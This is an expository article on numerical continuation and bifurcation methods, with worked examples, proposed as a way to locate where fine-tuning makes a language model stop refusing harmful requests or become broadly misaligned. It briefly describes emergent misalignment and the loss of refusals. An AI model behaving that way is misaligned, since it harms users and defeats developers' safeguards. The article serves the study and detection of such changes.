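# Continuation methods for tracing how model behavior changes along parameter paths

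## What are continuation methods, and why apply them to fine-tuning?

Numerical continuation is a family of methods for following the solutions of an equation while one number in the equation changes. The equation has the form

F(x, λ) = 0,

where x is the unknown, usually a long list of numbers, and λ is the continuation parameter, the single number that the user varies. F returns as many numbers as x contains, so at any fixed λ there are as many equations as unknowns. The user starts from a known solution, moves λ a little, takes the old solution as a first guess for the new one, corrects the guess with an ordinary equation solver, and repeats. The result is a string of points along a solution branch, meaning a connected curve of solutions. Bifurcation theory, the companion subject, classifies the points where branches fold, cross or vanish, and where a small change in λ can therefore have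 a large effect.

Fine-tuning a language model can also produce changes that look sudden, such as when a model that used to decline harmful requests starts to comply with them. Continuation might be able to find the point where that happens. Nobody appears to have run a full continuation on a fine-tuned language model, though researchers have tried parts of the idea on much smaller networks.

### A rod on a spring

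A plastic ruler pressed from above stays straight until the load reaches a certain value, and then it bows sideways. A simpler device does the same thing and fits in one line of algebra. A stiff rod stands on a hinge, and a spring at the hinge pulls it upright. Let φ be the tilt of the rod in radians, and let λ be the load times the length of the rod, divided by the stiffness of the spring. The load tips the rod in proportion to λ sin φ and the spring resists in proportion to φ, so the rod can rest wherever

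F(φ, λ) = λ sin φ − φ = 0.

The upright position φ = 0 always solves this, and it is the only solution up to λ = 1. Above that, two more solutions exist, one leaning left and one leaning right.

Suppose the calculation starts at λ = 1.2, where the rod leans by 58.8 degrees, and then lowers the load to λ = 1.1. Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces a curve with its tangent line and solves that easier problem, moves the guess from 58.8 degrees to 47.4, then 43.5, then 42.9, which is correct to one decimal place. That answer becomes the guess for the next load. At λ = 1.01 the rod leans by 14 degrees, and at λ = 1 the leaning solution merges with the upright one at a branch point, a place where branches cross.

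A calculation that started from the upright rod and raised the load would have returned φ = 0 at every step, even at loads that would make a real rod fall over. This is because an equation solver finds resting positions whether or not they are stable.

*Bifurcation Curve Detection with Deflation for Multiparametric PDEs* (Kumar, Pichi and Rozza, 2026) lists buckling plates and beams, flow in channels and Bose–Einstein condensates among the physical systems that behave this way. A bifurcation diagram, the usual way to display this behavior, plots one number computed from the solution (here, the tilt) against λ.

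### The implicit function theorem

There is a theorem behind the hope that the old solution makes a good guess. Write F_x for the matrix of partial derivatives of F with respect to x. Suppose that F(x₀, λ₀) = 0, that F and F_x are continuous near this point, and that F_x is invertible there. Then for every λ close enough to λ₀ there is exactly one solution x(λ) near x₀, and it varies continuously with λ. If F is also continuously differentiable in λ, so is the solution, and differentiating F(x(λ), λ) = 0 gives its speed:

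dx/dλ = −F_x⁻¹ F_λ.

So while F_x stays invertible, the solution moves smoothly and cannot jump. This is no longer guaranteed when F_x becomes singular, meaning that x can change in some direction without changing F to first order. For the rod, F_x is the number λ cos φ − 1. On the leaning branch, it is −0.38 at λ = 1.2 and −0.02 at λ = 1.01, and it reaches zero at λ = 1. The tilt is more than five times as sensitive to the load at λ = 1.01 as at λ = 1.2.

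How close is "close enough"? Keller (1986), in *Lectures on Numerical Methods In Bifurcation Problems*, derived a bound on the step in λ for which the theorem still guarantees a solution. When F_x is nearly singular, the largest guaranteed step is approximately

1 / (4M²K₀K₁ + 2MK₂).

M is a bound on the size of F_x⁻¹, K₀ measures how strongly F depends on λ, and K₁ and K₂ measure how fast F_x changes with x and with λ. Close to a singular point the M² term dominates, so doubling M cuts the guaranteed step to roughly a quarter. Keller remarks that shrinking steps are the first sign a user sees of an approaching singularity. The bound is a worst case, so a solver may well succeed with longer steps, but it explains why the method slows down near a singular point.

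The theorem guarantees that a solution exists, but not that it is stable. Doedel (2006) illustrates the theorem in *Numerical Analysis of Nonlinear Equations*, under the heading "Persistence of Solutions", with a model of fish, sharks and a fishing quota λ. With no fishing, the model has a stable state with a fish population of 1/3 and a shark population of 2, in scaled units. F_x is invertible there, so the state persists under a small quota. As the quota grows, the fish population on this branch stays at 1/3 and the shark population falls almost linearly to about 0.37. At a quota near 0.67, the steady state loses its stability and both populations start to oscillate. Near 0.70, both collapse to zero. The eigenvalues of F_x give warning of this because they show how the system responds to a small disturbance, whereas the population counts change gently until the oscillations start.

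### Origins and software

In the introduction to their textbook on continuation, Allgower and Georg (1990) trace the method back to Poincaré and Klein in the 1880s, and its use for solving systems of nonlinear equations to Lahaye in 1934. Kuznetsov (2013), in *Exploring Borders of Chaos*, an inaugural lecture on the history of the field, credits Poincaré with introducing the notion of a bifurcation as well. Research groups started writing continuation programs in the early 1970s but released few of them, and free packages became common only in the mid-1980s. One of these was AUTO86, which Eusebius Doedel wrote at Caltech. AUTO relies on pseudo-arclength continuation, which Herbert Keller developed in the 1970s. This technique steps along the solution curve itself and treats λ as one more unknown.

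MatCont, a MATLAB package, followed in 2003. *MATCONT*, a paper by the package's developers (Dhooge, Govaerts and Kuznetsov, 2003), describes AUTO as "computationally advanced but very difficult to use". It also reports that universities were the main users of such software, with industrial use limited to chemical engineering and some aerospace research. Kumar and colleagues name both packages, along with the newer COCO, as the well-established tools.

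### Fine-tuning as an equation

A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs and a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights w. The loss L(w) measures how badly the outputs fit the training data. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly replacing w with w − η∇L(w), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is a small step size. It stops at a stationary point, where ∇L(w) = 0.

That last equation connects training to continuation. The unknown x becomes the weights and F becomes the gradient of the loss. F_x is then the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is singular when the loss has zero curvature in some direction.

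Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a much smaller and more specialized set of data. A LoRA adapter reduces the resources needed by freezing the original weights and training only a small low-rank matrix product added to them. Two changes in behavior matter most here. The first is the loss of refusals. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a crime, and later fine-tuning can weaken or remove these refusals. The second is emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also give malicious advice about unrelated matters.

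To see such changes, a developer needs a behavior readout, a number computed from the model's outputs, such as the share of a fixed set of harmful prompts that the model refuses. Readouts take time and computing power, so developers often calculate them for only a few checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. Suppose the refusal rate is 97% at step 400 and 30% at step 600. The decline may have been steady, or it may have taken ten steps. If it was steady, stopping at step 500 would have preserved some of the refusals, and a readout at step 450 would have given some warning. If it took ten steps, the model at step 400 may have been very close to the drop, and a model that passes every test could stop refusing most harmful prompts after training on slightly more of the same data. A harmful phase could also begin and end between two checkpoints, where no test would detect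 it.

Testing more points helps but takes more computation. *Numerical Continuation of Bifurcations* (Wagenknecht and Sieber, 2005) compares plain simulation to mapping the British mainland, and dividing it into England, Wales and Scotland, by testing a fine grid of points. A surveyor who found one point on a border and then walked along the border would need far fewer tests. Continuation offers roughly the same saving when there are two or more settings to vary.

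The advantage of continuation is less obvious when only one setting varies. If the readout crosses its threshold just once, repeatedly halving the interval will find the crossing, and ten halvings narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original width. Each halving might require a training run, but so might each continuation step. The stronger reasons to use continuation are that, in principle, the curvature of the loss could indicate that a change is approaching, and the method can find other solutions at the same value of λ.

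### Three kinds of path

Let A be the model before fine-tuning and B the model after it. Several parameter paths lead from A to B, and a sudden change in behavior along one is weak evidence that behavior also changes suddenly along the others.

The simplest path is the straight line between the two sets of weights, (1−λ)A + λB, with λ running from 0 to 1. This method, called weight interpolation, needs no training beyond A and B, and a developer can place as many points on the line as the readout budget allows. But the models between A and B are weighted averages, and in general they do not solve the equation that sets the gradient of the loss to zero, for any training setting in use.

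A training run also traces a path, the sequence of weights that gradient descent visits on the way from A to B. The step number is not a parameter like λ, because the weights at step 500 depend on everything that happened before and are not the solution of an equation for step 500. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, adds that random batches of data drive the process with noise, and that its rule changes during training because the data and the step size change.

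Training time can still serve as a parameter if the unknown is something other than the weights. In *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025) studied a network of 81 neurons whose activity settles into stored patterns. They froze the weights at successive moments of training and examined which patterns the activity could settle into each time. The unknown in their equation is the network's activity, and training only supplies the weights.

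Continuation theory describes a different object, the branch of trained solutions that appears when a training setting varies. Let λ be the share of new data in the training mixture, so that the loss is

L(w, λ) = (1−λ) L_old(w) + λ L_new(w),

and follow the solutions of ∇L(w, λ) = 0, with the gradient taken in w, as λ goes from 0 to 1. Every point on this branch is a fully trained model with its own data mixture, and training at each new λ starts from the model at the previous one. (Strictly, A lies on the branch only if its training reached a stationary point of the old loss.) Pathak and Paffenroth (2025), in *Principled Curriculum Learning using Parameter Continuation Methods*, set up the equation in this form, with an easy problem at λ = 0 and a hard one at λ = 1, and state the implicit function theorem for the weights of a network. *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (2026) likewise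 follows the zero-gradient solutions of a two-layer network from λ = 0 to λ = 1, restarting the optimizer from the last solution each time.

A toy model with two weights shows how far apart the paths can be. The old loss is ½(w₁² + 10w₂²), with its minimum at (0, 0), and the new loss is ½(10(w₁−1)² + (w₂−1)²), with its minimum at (1, 1). Halfway along the straight line between them, the weights are (0.5, 0.5). Training on an equal mixture of the two losses ends at about (0.91, 0.09). Gradient descent on the new loss from (0, 0), with very small steps, passes through neither point. When w₁ reaches 0.91, w₂ is already at 0.21. A readout that depends on w₂ could therefore cross its threshold early on one path and late on another, even though all three paths have the same endpoints.

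In this toy model the branch cannot jump. The Hessian of the mixed loss has curvatures 1 + 9λ and 10 − 9λ, which are both positive for every λ between 0 and 1, so the implicit function theorem applies along the whole path. A real network has no such formula, and its curvature may reach zero somewhere between A and B.

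## How does a path-following algorithm pass a turning point or change branches?

Unlike the toy model with two weights, the following loss has a branch that can jump, although it has only a single weight θ:

L(θ, λ) = θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 − λθ.

Its gradient is F(θ, λ) = θ³ − θ − λ and its curvature is F_θ = 3θ² − 1. At λ = 0 the loss has two equally deep minima, at θ = −1 and θ = 1, with a maximum between them at θ = 0. Raising λ tilts the loss, making the right-hand minimum deeper than the left.

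### How a minimum disappears

The curvature is zero at θ = ±0.577. Solving F = 0 there gives λ = 0.385 for θ = −0.577 and λ = −0.385 for θ = 0.577. Both are turning points, or folds, where the branch reverses direction in λ. The stationary points form an S-shaped curve when plotted against λ. The curve follows the left-hand minimum up to λ = 0.385, turns back along the maximum, and turns again at λ = −0.385 to continue along the right-hand minimum.

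Suppose we train a model until it settles at θ = −1, then raise λ slowly, letting gradient descent settle again at each new value. The minimum drifts to −0.879 at λ = 0.2 and to −0.714 at λ = 0.35. At λ = 0.385 it merges with the maximum and both vanish. Gradient descent then moves to the only minimum left, at θ = 1.155, and the loss drops from 0.083 to −0.667. The right-hand minimum has had the lower loss since λ passed zero, but gradient descent only moves downhill from its current position, and until λ = 0.385 the maximum lay between the two minima.

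Lowering λ again does not reverse the jump at the same place. The weight stays on the right-hand branch until that branch ends at λ = −0.385. This is hysteresis, and it means that the value of λ alone does not determine the trained weight:

| λ | θ as λ rises | θ as λ falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1.160 | −1.160 |
| −0.2 | −1.088 | 0.879 |
| 0 | −1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | −0.879 | 1.088 |
| 0.4 | 1.160 | 1.160 |

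The same curve occurs in engineered devices. In *Numerical bifurcation analysis of post-contact states in mathematical models of Micro-Electromechanical Systems*, Naudet and Lindsay (2023) computed the resting shapes of a microscopic elastic membrane that a voltage pulls towards a plate. Above a critical voltage, the membrane snaps onto the plate. At voltages between two folds, their one-dimensional model has two stable states (membrane apart and membrane in contact) and an unstable one. To free the membrane, the operator has to lower the voltage well below the value that pulled it down.

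### Stepping in λ

The method from the rod example, which fixes the next λ and solves for x, is called natural-parameter continuation. In each step, a predictor supplies a guess, and a corrector, usually Newton's method, turns the guess into a solution.

The simplest predictor uses the last solution as the guess for the next one. A secant predictor extends a straight line through the last two solutions. With equal steps, this means doubling the last solution and subtracting the one before. *Physics-informed neural networks for high-dimensional solutions and snaking bifurcations in nonlinear lattices* (Shahab, Suheri and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula. A tangent predictor uses the slope dx/dλ from the implicit function theorem, which requires one extra linear solve. In the worked example, the solutions at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2 are known and the next target is λ = 0.3, where the true answer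 is −0.786. The last solution is off by 0.092, the secant guess by 0.026 and the tangent guess by 0.016.

The program also has to choose the step length. *PAMPAC* (2013), which presents a parallel version of continuation, describes the basic loop. If the corrector converges, the program accepts the point and moves on. Otherwise, it rejects the step and tries again. A common rule is to halve the step after a failure and lengthen it after a quick success.

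None of this helps at a fold. From λ = 0.38, where θ = −0.630, even a step of 0.005 goes past the end of the branch. Shorter steps succeed for a while, but they get closer and closer to a point just below λ = 0.385 and never pass it. *PAMPAC* points out that the difficulty remains however small the step is, because the solution the program is trying to compute does not exist.

A corrector that converges to a different branch is worse than one that stalls, because a stall at least shows that something is wrong. For example, in a step from the solution at λ = 0.3 to λ = 0.4, Newton's method produces −0.670, then −0.581, where the curvature is only 0.012. Newton's method divides by the curvature, so the next update is much larger. The iterates go to 0.655 and then 3.35, and settle at 1.160, a valid solution on the other branch. *Adaptive stochastic continuation with a modified lifting procedure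 applied to complex systems* (2020) describes the same two outcomes when the predictor overshoots a bifurcation: the corrector either fails to converge or lands on the wrong branch.

### Pseudo-arclength continuation

The S-curve itself is perfectly smooth at the fold. Only the habit of describing it by λ breaks down there, since λ stops increasing along it. With λ as one more unknown, pseudo-arclength continuation has more unknowns than equations, so it adds an equation that fixes the length of the step along the curve:

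N(x, λ) = ẋ₀ᵀ(x − x₀) + λ̇₀(λ − λ₀) − Δs = 0.

Here (x₀, λ₀) is the current point, (ẋ₀, λ̇₀) is the tangent to the branch at that point, scaled to length 1, and Δs is the step. The equation describes a plane at right angles to the tangent, a distance Δs ahead. The next point lies where the branch crosses this plane. The full algorithm is:

1. Compute the unit tangent at the current point. It satisfies F_x ẋ₀ + F_λ λ̇₀ = 0.
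2. Predict the next point by moving a distance Δs along the tangent.
3. Correct the prediction by applying Newton's method to F = 0 and N = 0 together, changing x and λ at the same time.
4. If Newton's method does not converge, shorten Δs and go back to step 2. If it converges quickly, lengthen Δs for the next point.
5. Compute the tangent at the new point, choose its sign so that the path continues forwards, and repeat.

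Suppose the calculation has reached θ = −0.7, λ = 0.357 on the left-hand branch, a little before the fold. The curvature there is 0.47, the unit tangent in (θ, λ) is (0.905, 0.425), and a step of Δs = 0.2 predicts (−0.519, 0.442). No stationary point with θ near −0.5 exists at λ = 0.442, so a corrector that held λ fixed would fail or jump. With λ free, the first Newton correction gives (−0.487, 0.373) and the second gives (−0.486, 0.371), which is on the branch to three decimal places. The curvature at the new point is −0.29, so the calculation has passed the fold and is now on the maximum, without landing on the fold itself.

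In each correction, the program solves a linear system with the bordered matrix

[ F_x  F_λ ]
[ ẋ₀ᵀ  λ̇₀ ].

This is the old matrix F_x with one extra row and one extra column. In the example F_λ = −1, so at the fold, where F_θ = 0, the matrix has rows (0, −1) and (0.905, 0.425). Its determinant is 0.905, so it is invertible. As θ goes from −0.7 to −0.486 with this same tangent in the bottom row, the determinant falls from 1.10 through 0.905 to 0.78, so the matrix stays invertible for the whole step.

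Keller gives the general condition. If F_x is singular with a single null direction φ, so that F_x φ = 0, the bordered matrix is invertible exactly when F_λ lies outside the range of F_x and the extra row is not orthogonal to φ. At an ordinary fold, the first condition holds, and the second holds for any sufficiently short step because the tangent at the fold points along φ.

The extra equation adds little computation. Keller's bordering algorithm solves two systems with the original matrix F_x, one with F_λ on the right-hand side and one with the current error, and combines the solutions using a few dot products. Very close to the fold, F_x is almost singular and both solutions become enormous, but their large parts cancel when combined. This cancellation loses some digits, but the result is still usable if the linear solver reorders the matrix's rows and columns sensibly.

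The algorithm must choose which direction to follow along the tangent. At (−0.486, 0.371) there are two unit tangents, (0.960, −0.281) and (−0.960, 0.281). A program that always chose the one with increasing λ would go back the way it came. Keller's rule is to choose the tangent whose dot product with the previous tangent is positive. Here that is the first tangent, with a dot product of 0.75, and the next step of 0.2 arrives at (−0.305, 0.277). Further steps pass through the maximum at (0, 0), go around the second fold and reach the right-hand minimum.

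The relative scaling of x and λ also matters. If x has a million components and each moves by 0.001, x moves a distance of 1, and a change of 0.01 in λ adds almost nothing to the total distance. Keller recommends weighting the two parts so that λ still influences the step.

There are other ways to fix the step. *Adaptive stochastic continuation with a modified lifting procedure applied to complex systems* describes a corrector that searches for the next point on a circle of radius Δs around the last one. Shahab and colleagues sometimes prescribe the growth in the size of the solution, which works if no two solutions have the same size. In the worked example, one could step in θ because each θ corresponds to exactly one λ. With many unknowns, it is rarely obvious in advance which quantity will keep increasing, but the tangent determines the step direction automatically.

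The method also works in physical experiments. In *Experimental continuation of periodic orbits through a fold* (2008), experimenters drove a pendulum at a fixed frequency and varied the strength of the drive. They used the method to follow a stable rotation through a fold and onto the unstable rotation beyond. Near the fold, the rotation changed so rapidly that it would have been very hard to find by tuning the drive by hand, even from the stable side, but the arclength equations stayed well-conditioned. Computer-assisted proofs also have trouble at folds. *Efficient Rigorous Continuation via Chebyshev Series Expansion I* (2026) proves that a true branch lies close to a computed one. The proof breaks down at a fold if λ is the parameter, so the paper switches to pseudo-arclength there.

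### What the unstable part is good for

Keller proves that one eigenvalue of F_x changes sign at an ordinary fold. If the solutions on one side are stable, those on the other are unstable. For a loss with many weights, a minimum turns into a saddle, a stationary point from which the loss falls in one direction and rises in all the others. Gradient descent almost never settles on a saddle, but Newton's method can.

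The unstable solution marks the edge of the region from which gradient descent returns to the minimum. At λ = 0.2 the minimum is at −0.879 and the unstable solution at −0.209, so a disturbance has to move the weight by 0.67 to push it over. At λ = 0.35 the gap is down to 0.29, and it closes completely at the fold. (Random batches of data supply such disturbances, so a noisy training run can jump before the fold.)

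The curvature at the minimum is also a warning sign, though a rather late one. It is 2 at λ = 0 and still 0.86 at λ = 0.3, almost four-fifths of the way to the fold. At λ = 0.38 it is 0.19. Close to a fold, the curvature shrinks in proportion to the square root of the remaining distance in λ, so it falls fastest just before the fold.

### Branch points

At a fold, one curve turns around. At a branch point, two or more curves cross. The simplest symmetric case is the pitchfork,

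F(θ, λ) = θ³ − λθ = 0,

which is the gradient of the loss θ⁴/4 − λθ²/2. Below λ = 0 the only solution is θ = 0, a minimum. Above it, θ = 0 is a maximum and there are two new minima at θ = ±√λ. The rod on its spring behaves like this at λ = 1.

F_x is singular at both folds and branch points, so a program needs another test to tell them apart. Let ψ be the left null vector of F_x, so that ψᵀF_x = 0. The point is a fold if ψᵀF_λ is nonzero. If ψᵀF_λ is zero, F_λ lies in the range of F_x, and Keller shows that two branches cross there provided a quadratic equation for the tangents has two distinct real roots. With one unknown, ψ is 1, so the test reduces to checking whether F_λ is zero. The worked cubic has F_λ = −1 and therefore a fold, while the pitchfork has F_λ = −θ, which is zero at the origin.

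The Hessian of a loss is symmetric, so in training ψ is the flat direction. For the fine-tuning mixture of old and new data, F_λ at a stationary point equals ∇L_new / (1 − λ), so the test is whether the gradient of the new loss has a nonzero component along the flat direction. Without a symmetry or other special structure, nothing makes that component exactly zero, so a fold is more likely than a branch point.

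Special structure can be ordinary, however. Doedel's *Lecture Notes on Numerical Analysis of Nonlinear Equations* works out every steady state of the fish-and-shark model. An ocean with no fish and no sharks is a steady state at any fishing quota, because there are no animals to breed or be caught. This branch crosses another, with fish but no sharks, at a quota of 0.6. The derivative of F with respect to the quota is zero at the crossing, as the test requires.

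A second test uses the determinant of the bordered matrix, which keeps its sign through a fold but changes sign at an ordinary branch point. Along the solution θ = 0 of the pitchfork, the matrix has rows (−λ, 0) and (0, 1), so its determinant is −λ, which changes sign at λ = 0. The matrix is singular at the branch point, but this rarely stops the calculation. Keller shows that Newton's method converges inside a cone around the branch on each side of the point, and that a step along the tangent can jump from one cone to the other. The program therefore tends to continue along the same branch, as it does with the upright rod.

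### Reducing the problem to one unknown

Lyapunov–Schmidt reduction justifies studying equations in a single unknown, even though a trained model has many weights. If F_x has only one flat direction at the singular point, the implicit function theorem still applies to the equations in all the other directions. Solving those equations for the other unknowns and substituting the result leaves a single equation for the distance a along the flat direction.

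Here is an example with two weights, a and w:

L = w²/2 − wa² + 3a⁴/4 − λa²/2.

At the origin the curvature is 1 along w and −λ along a, so a is the flat direction when λ = 0. Setting the derivative in w to zero gives w = a². Substituting this into the derivative in a, which is −2wa + 3a³ − λa, and setting the result to zero gives a³ − λa = 0, which is the pitchfork equation again. Setting w to zero instead would give 3a³ − λa = 0, which at λ = 0.09 wrongly puts the new minima at a = ±0.17 instead of ±0.3.

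*The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* carries out this reduction for a general loss and shows that the single remaining equation sets the slope of a reduced loss to zero. In this example, the reduced loss is a⁴/4 − λa²/2. The paper then classifies what can happen at the singular point. If the original branch continues on both sides, one other branch generally crosses it, which is called a transcritical bifurcation. If the reduced loss is also the same for a and −a, the result is a pitchfork. If no branch has to continue, the typical event is a fold. The reduction and the classification both assume a single flat direction, but large networks have a great many.

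### Switching to another branch

To follow a branch that crosses the current one, the program needs one point on the new branch. Keller lists five ways to find such a point, and three of them are easy to try on the pitchfork.

The most direct way to switch branches is to compute both tangents at the branch point by solving the quadratic equation. Its coefficients contain second derivatives of F, which can be approximated accurately enough by differences between first derivatives at nearby points. For the pitchfork, the equation reduces to θ̇λ̇ = 0, so one tangent has θ̇ = 0 (the branch already known) and the other has λ̇ = 0. An arclength step along the second tangent leads onto the new branch.

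Another approach takes less computation. It moves a distance ε sideways from the known branch and solves for a point on a line parallel to the old tangent. With ε = 0.3, the program fixes θ = 0.3 and solves 0.027 − 0.3λ = 0, which gives λ = 0.09, so the point (0.3, 0.09) is on the new branch. If ε is too small, Newton's method may return to the branch point.

The third approach is to break the branch point on purpose. Add a small constant and follow the solutions of

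θ³ − λθ − q = 0

with q = 0.01. The crossing is gone. The solution starts near zero at negative λ, reaches 0.215 at λ = 0, and continues smoothly to 0.717 at λ = 0.5. Setting q back to zero and correcting once more gives 0.707, a point on the upper arm of the original pitchfork. Using q = −0.01 leads to the lower arm.

The same equation shows how folds and pitchforks are related. Holding λ at 1 and varying q gives the cubic from the worked example, with folds at q = ±0.385. Keller, who encounters this equation in a population model, shows that the folds for all values of λ lie on the curve λ³ = 27q²/4. At λ = 0.5 the folds are at q = ±0.136, so the hysteresis loop is narrower, and at λ = 0 they merge and the loop disappears. Larger problems have no such formula, but a program can follow a fold as a second parameter changes by adding the condition F_x φ = 0 to the system, with φ scaled to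 a fixed size.

### Branch jumping and missed branches

The imperfect pitchfork with q = 0.01 also shows how a calculation can jump to the wrong branch. Suppose a program starts at λ = −0.5, where the only solution is θ = 0.020, and uses each solution as the guess for the next. With steps of 0.1 in λ, it reaches θ = 0.717 at λ = 0.5, the correct end of the branch. With a single step of 1, it lands on θ = −0.020, an unstable solution on a different branch. Two steps of 0.5 also give −0.020, so halving the step length would seem to confirm the wrong answer. Kumar and colleagues warn that long steps can cause such jumps or skip a bifurcation, while very short steps take too much computation. As a compromise, they use arclength steps of adjustable length.

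An abrupt change along a computed path may mean that the original branch ended at a fold, or that the branch still exists and the solver left it. Retracing the path from the last good point in much shorter steps, with the tangent as predictor, can usually distinguish these cases. If the curvature approaches zero and λ turns back, the branch has folded.

Programs often look for singular points by checking the sign of the determinant of F_x after each step. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so its sign changes when one of them crosses zero. But if two cross during the same step, the sign changes cancel and the check misses both. Suppose two directions have curvatures 0.50 − λ and 0.52 − λ, and the program steps from λ = 0.45 to λ = 0.55. The determinant goes from 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.0035 to (−0.05) × (−0.03) = 0.0015, so it stays positive even though the solution has changed from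 a minimum to a maximum in these two directions. Counting the negative eigenvalues would reveal the change, since the count goes from zero to two.

Shorter steps can separate two crossings that are close together, but they don't help if symmetry makes both eigenvalues cross at the same λ, because the determinant then touches zero without changing sign. Naudet and Lindsay therefore watch for a small determinant as well as a change of sign. When the determinant drops below a threshold, they stop following the branch and solve a larger system for the exact branch point, which includes the condition that the null vector is orthogonal to F_λ. The determinant is easy to obtain if the program has already factorized F_x, but Farrell, Beentjes and Birkisson (2016), in *The computation of disconnected bifurcation diagrams*, note that it is very hard to estimate when the problem is so large that the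 program has to use an iterative linear solver.

Even a perfect test for singular points finds only branches connected to the starting point. With q = 0.01, the lower arm of the broken pitchfork appears at a fold at λ = 0.088 and never touches the upper one, so a program that starts at negative λ and follows its branch will not find the lower arm. Some disconnected branches are closed loops, called isolas. Farrell and colleagues stress that pitchforks and transcritical crossings generally break apart under a small perturbation, so disconnected branches are common.

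Their remedy is deflation, which changes the equation so that Newton's method cannot converge to a solution it has already found. If x₁ is a known solution at a fixed λ, the program replaces F(x) with

(1/‖x − x₁‖² + 1) F(x).

Any other solution of F = 0 still solves the new equation. Near x₁, F shrinks towards zero but the factor in front grows faster, so the product does not approach zero. Adding 1 to the factor keeps the product from shrinking towards zero far from x₁, where a solver could mistake a small value for a solution.

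For the broken pitchfork at λ = 0.5, Newton's method starting from 0.645, a solution at λ = 0.4, converges to 0.717 on the same branch. Deflating that solution and restarting from the same guess gives −0.020. Deflating both solutions and restarting from that guess again gives −0.697, on the lower arm. The cubic has no other solutions, so a fourth attempt cannot succeed.

Farrell and colleagues build a complete algorithm from this. At each new λ, it continues the known branches, deflates each solution, and then searches again from all the old guesses until it finds no new solutions. It needs no determinants or eigenvalues. Each step also takes little computation because, as Kumar and colleagues show, a Newton step for the deflated equation differs from the ordinary one only in length. They combine deflation with arclength steps so that their program can pass folds while it looks for other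 branches.

Deflation does not guarantee a complete list of solutions, so another branch may exist even when the search finds nothing new. Farrell and colleagues prove that the search succeeds if the guess is close enough to another solution and the equation is well-behaved around it, but users seldom know in advance whether these conditions hold. Symmetry can also limit the search. If both the problem and the guess are symmetric, every Newton iterate stays symmetric, so the search cannot reach an asymmetric solution unless the user perturbs the guess.

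## What would be followed during fine-tuning, and is every jump a bifurcation?

When the new data make up a share λ of the training mixture, the loss is

L(θ, λ) = (1−λ)L_A(θ) + λL_B(θ).

Here θ stands for the trainable weights, and L_A and L_B are the average losses on the old and the new data. Continuation would follow the zero-gradient weights θ*(λ), starting from the original model at λ = 0. The gradient changes with λ at the rate ∇L_B − ∇L_A, so the implicit function theorem gives the tangent to the branch, with H for the Hessian of the mixed loss, as

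θ′ = −H⁻¹(∇L_B − ∇L_A).

In the earlier toy model with two weights, ∇L_A is zero at λ = 0, ∇L_B is (−10, −1), and the curvatures are 1 and 10. The branch therefore starts with velocity (10, 0.1). The first weight moves a hundred times faster than the second because its gradient from the new data is ten times larger and its curvature from the old data is ten times smaller.

A developer who doesn't have the old data can substitute L_A = ½‖θ − θ_A‖² for the loss on that data, where θ_A is the original model's parameters. This penalizes any movement away from θ_A, so the original model is exactly a stationary point at λ = 0, and the Hessian there is the identity matrix. But the branch then shows the tradeoff between fitting the new data and staying close to θ_A, and it may differ from the branch obtained by gradually replacing the old data with the new.

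### How fast a behavior changes

Let b(θ) be a behavior readout, such as the average probability of refusal over a fixed set of prompts. By the chain rule, it changes along the branch at the rate

db/dλ = ∇bᵀθ′ = −∇bᵀH⁻¹(∇L_B − ∇L_A).

This requires a readout with a useful gradient, such as the probability or log-odds of a refusal. A count of refused prompts has no useful gradient because it stays constant until the response to a prompt switches between refusal and compliance, and then it changes by one.

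Writing g for ∇L_B − ∇L_A, and splitting the formula along the eigenvectors vᵢ of the Hessian, with curvatures hᵢ, gives

db/dλ = −Σᵢ (∇b·vᵢ)(g·vᵢ) / hᵢ.

A nearly flat direction makes the behavior change quickly only if the change in data moves the parameters along it and the readout changes along it. Many flat directions in a network meet neither condition. For example, doubling one factor of a LoRA adapter and halving the other doesn't change their product, so the model's outputs stay the same. The eigenvalues worth watching are those of directions for which both products in the numerator are nonzero.

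The formula also implies that a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behavior. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a related result for fine-tuning on a few examples with a squared-error loss. If the directions that fit those examples also affect the outputs on other inputs, those outputs must change by at least a certain amount, even if the weights stay close to the original model's. Their experiments cover only linear and simple non-linear models.

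### The same formula in influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) derives them by giving each example i its own weight in the loss and differentiating an observable at the optimum with respect to that weight. The chain rule and the implicit function theorem give the influence of example i on b as

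−∇bᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on that example. Raising λ moves weight from the old examples to the new ones, so db/dλ is the average influence of the new examples minus the average influence of the old ones. Anyone who can compute influence scores for a refusal readout can also estimate the slope of refusals along the branch.

*Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the derivation assumes training has converged to a unique optimum with a positive definite Hessian. Language models generally do not meet these conditions. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that the Hessian can be singular and uses a damped inverse, which adds a small positive number to every curvature. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence functions in neural networks then approximate the "proximal Bregman response function"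 instead, which is the response to a change in the data when the model must also stay close to its current weights.

Damping is a problem for continuation because it hides the growth in inverse curvature that signals a fold. In a direction with curvature 0.01, the exact formula multiplies the gradient by 100, but damping of 0.1 reduces that factor to about 9. At the fold, where the curvature is zero, the exact factor is infinite and the damped factor is 10.

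*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three approximations by retraining GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data. On average, the examples with high influence scores were relevant to the output, but they did not always contain the grammatical property or fact under study, and the kind of relevance varied with the setting. A slope computed this way may help in choosing where to look, but it needs to be checked against an actual training run.

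### Solving for a threshold

Suppose the developer wants the value of λ at which the refusal probability falls to c = 0.5. There is no need to take small steps and look for it. Adding the equation

b(θ) − c = 0

to the zero-gradient condition gives as many equations as unknowns, counting λ as an unknown. The new equation takes the place of the arclength equation, and Newton's method solves for θ and λ together using the matrix

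[ H  ∇L_B − ∇L_A ]
[ ∇bᵀ  0 ].

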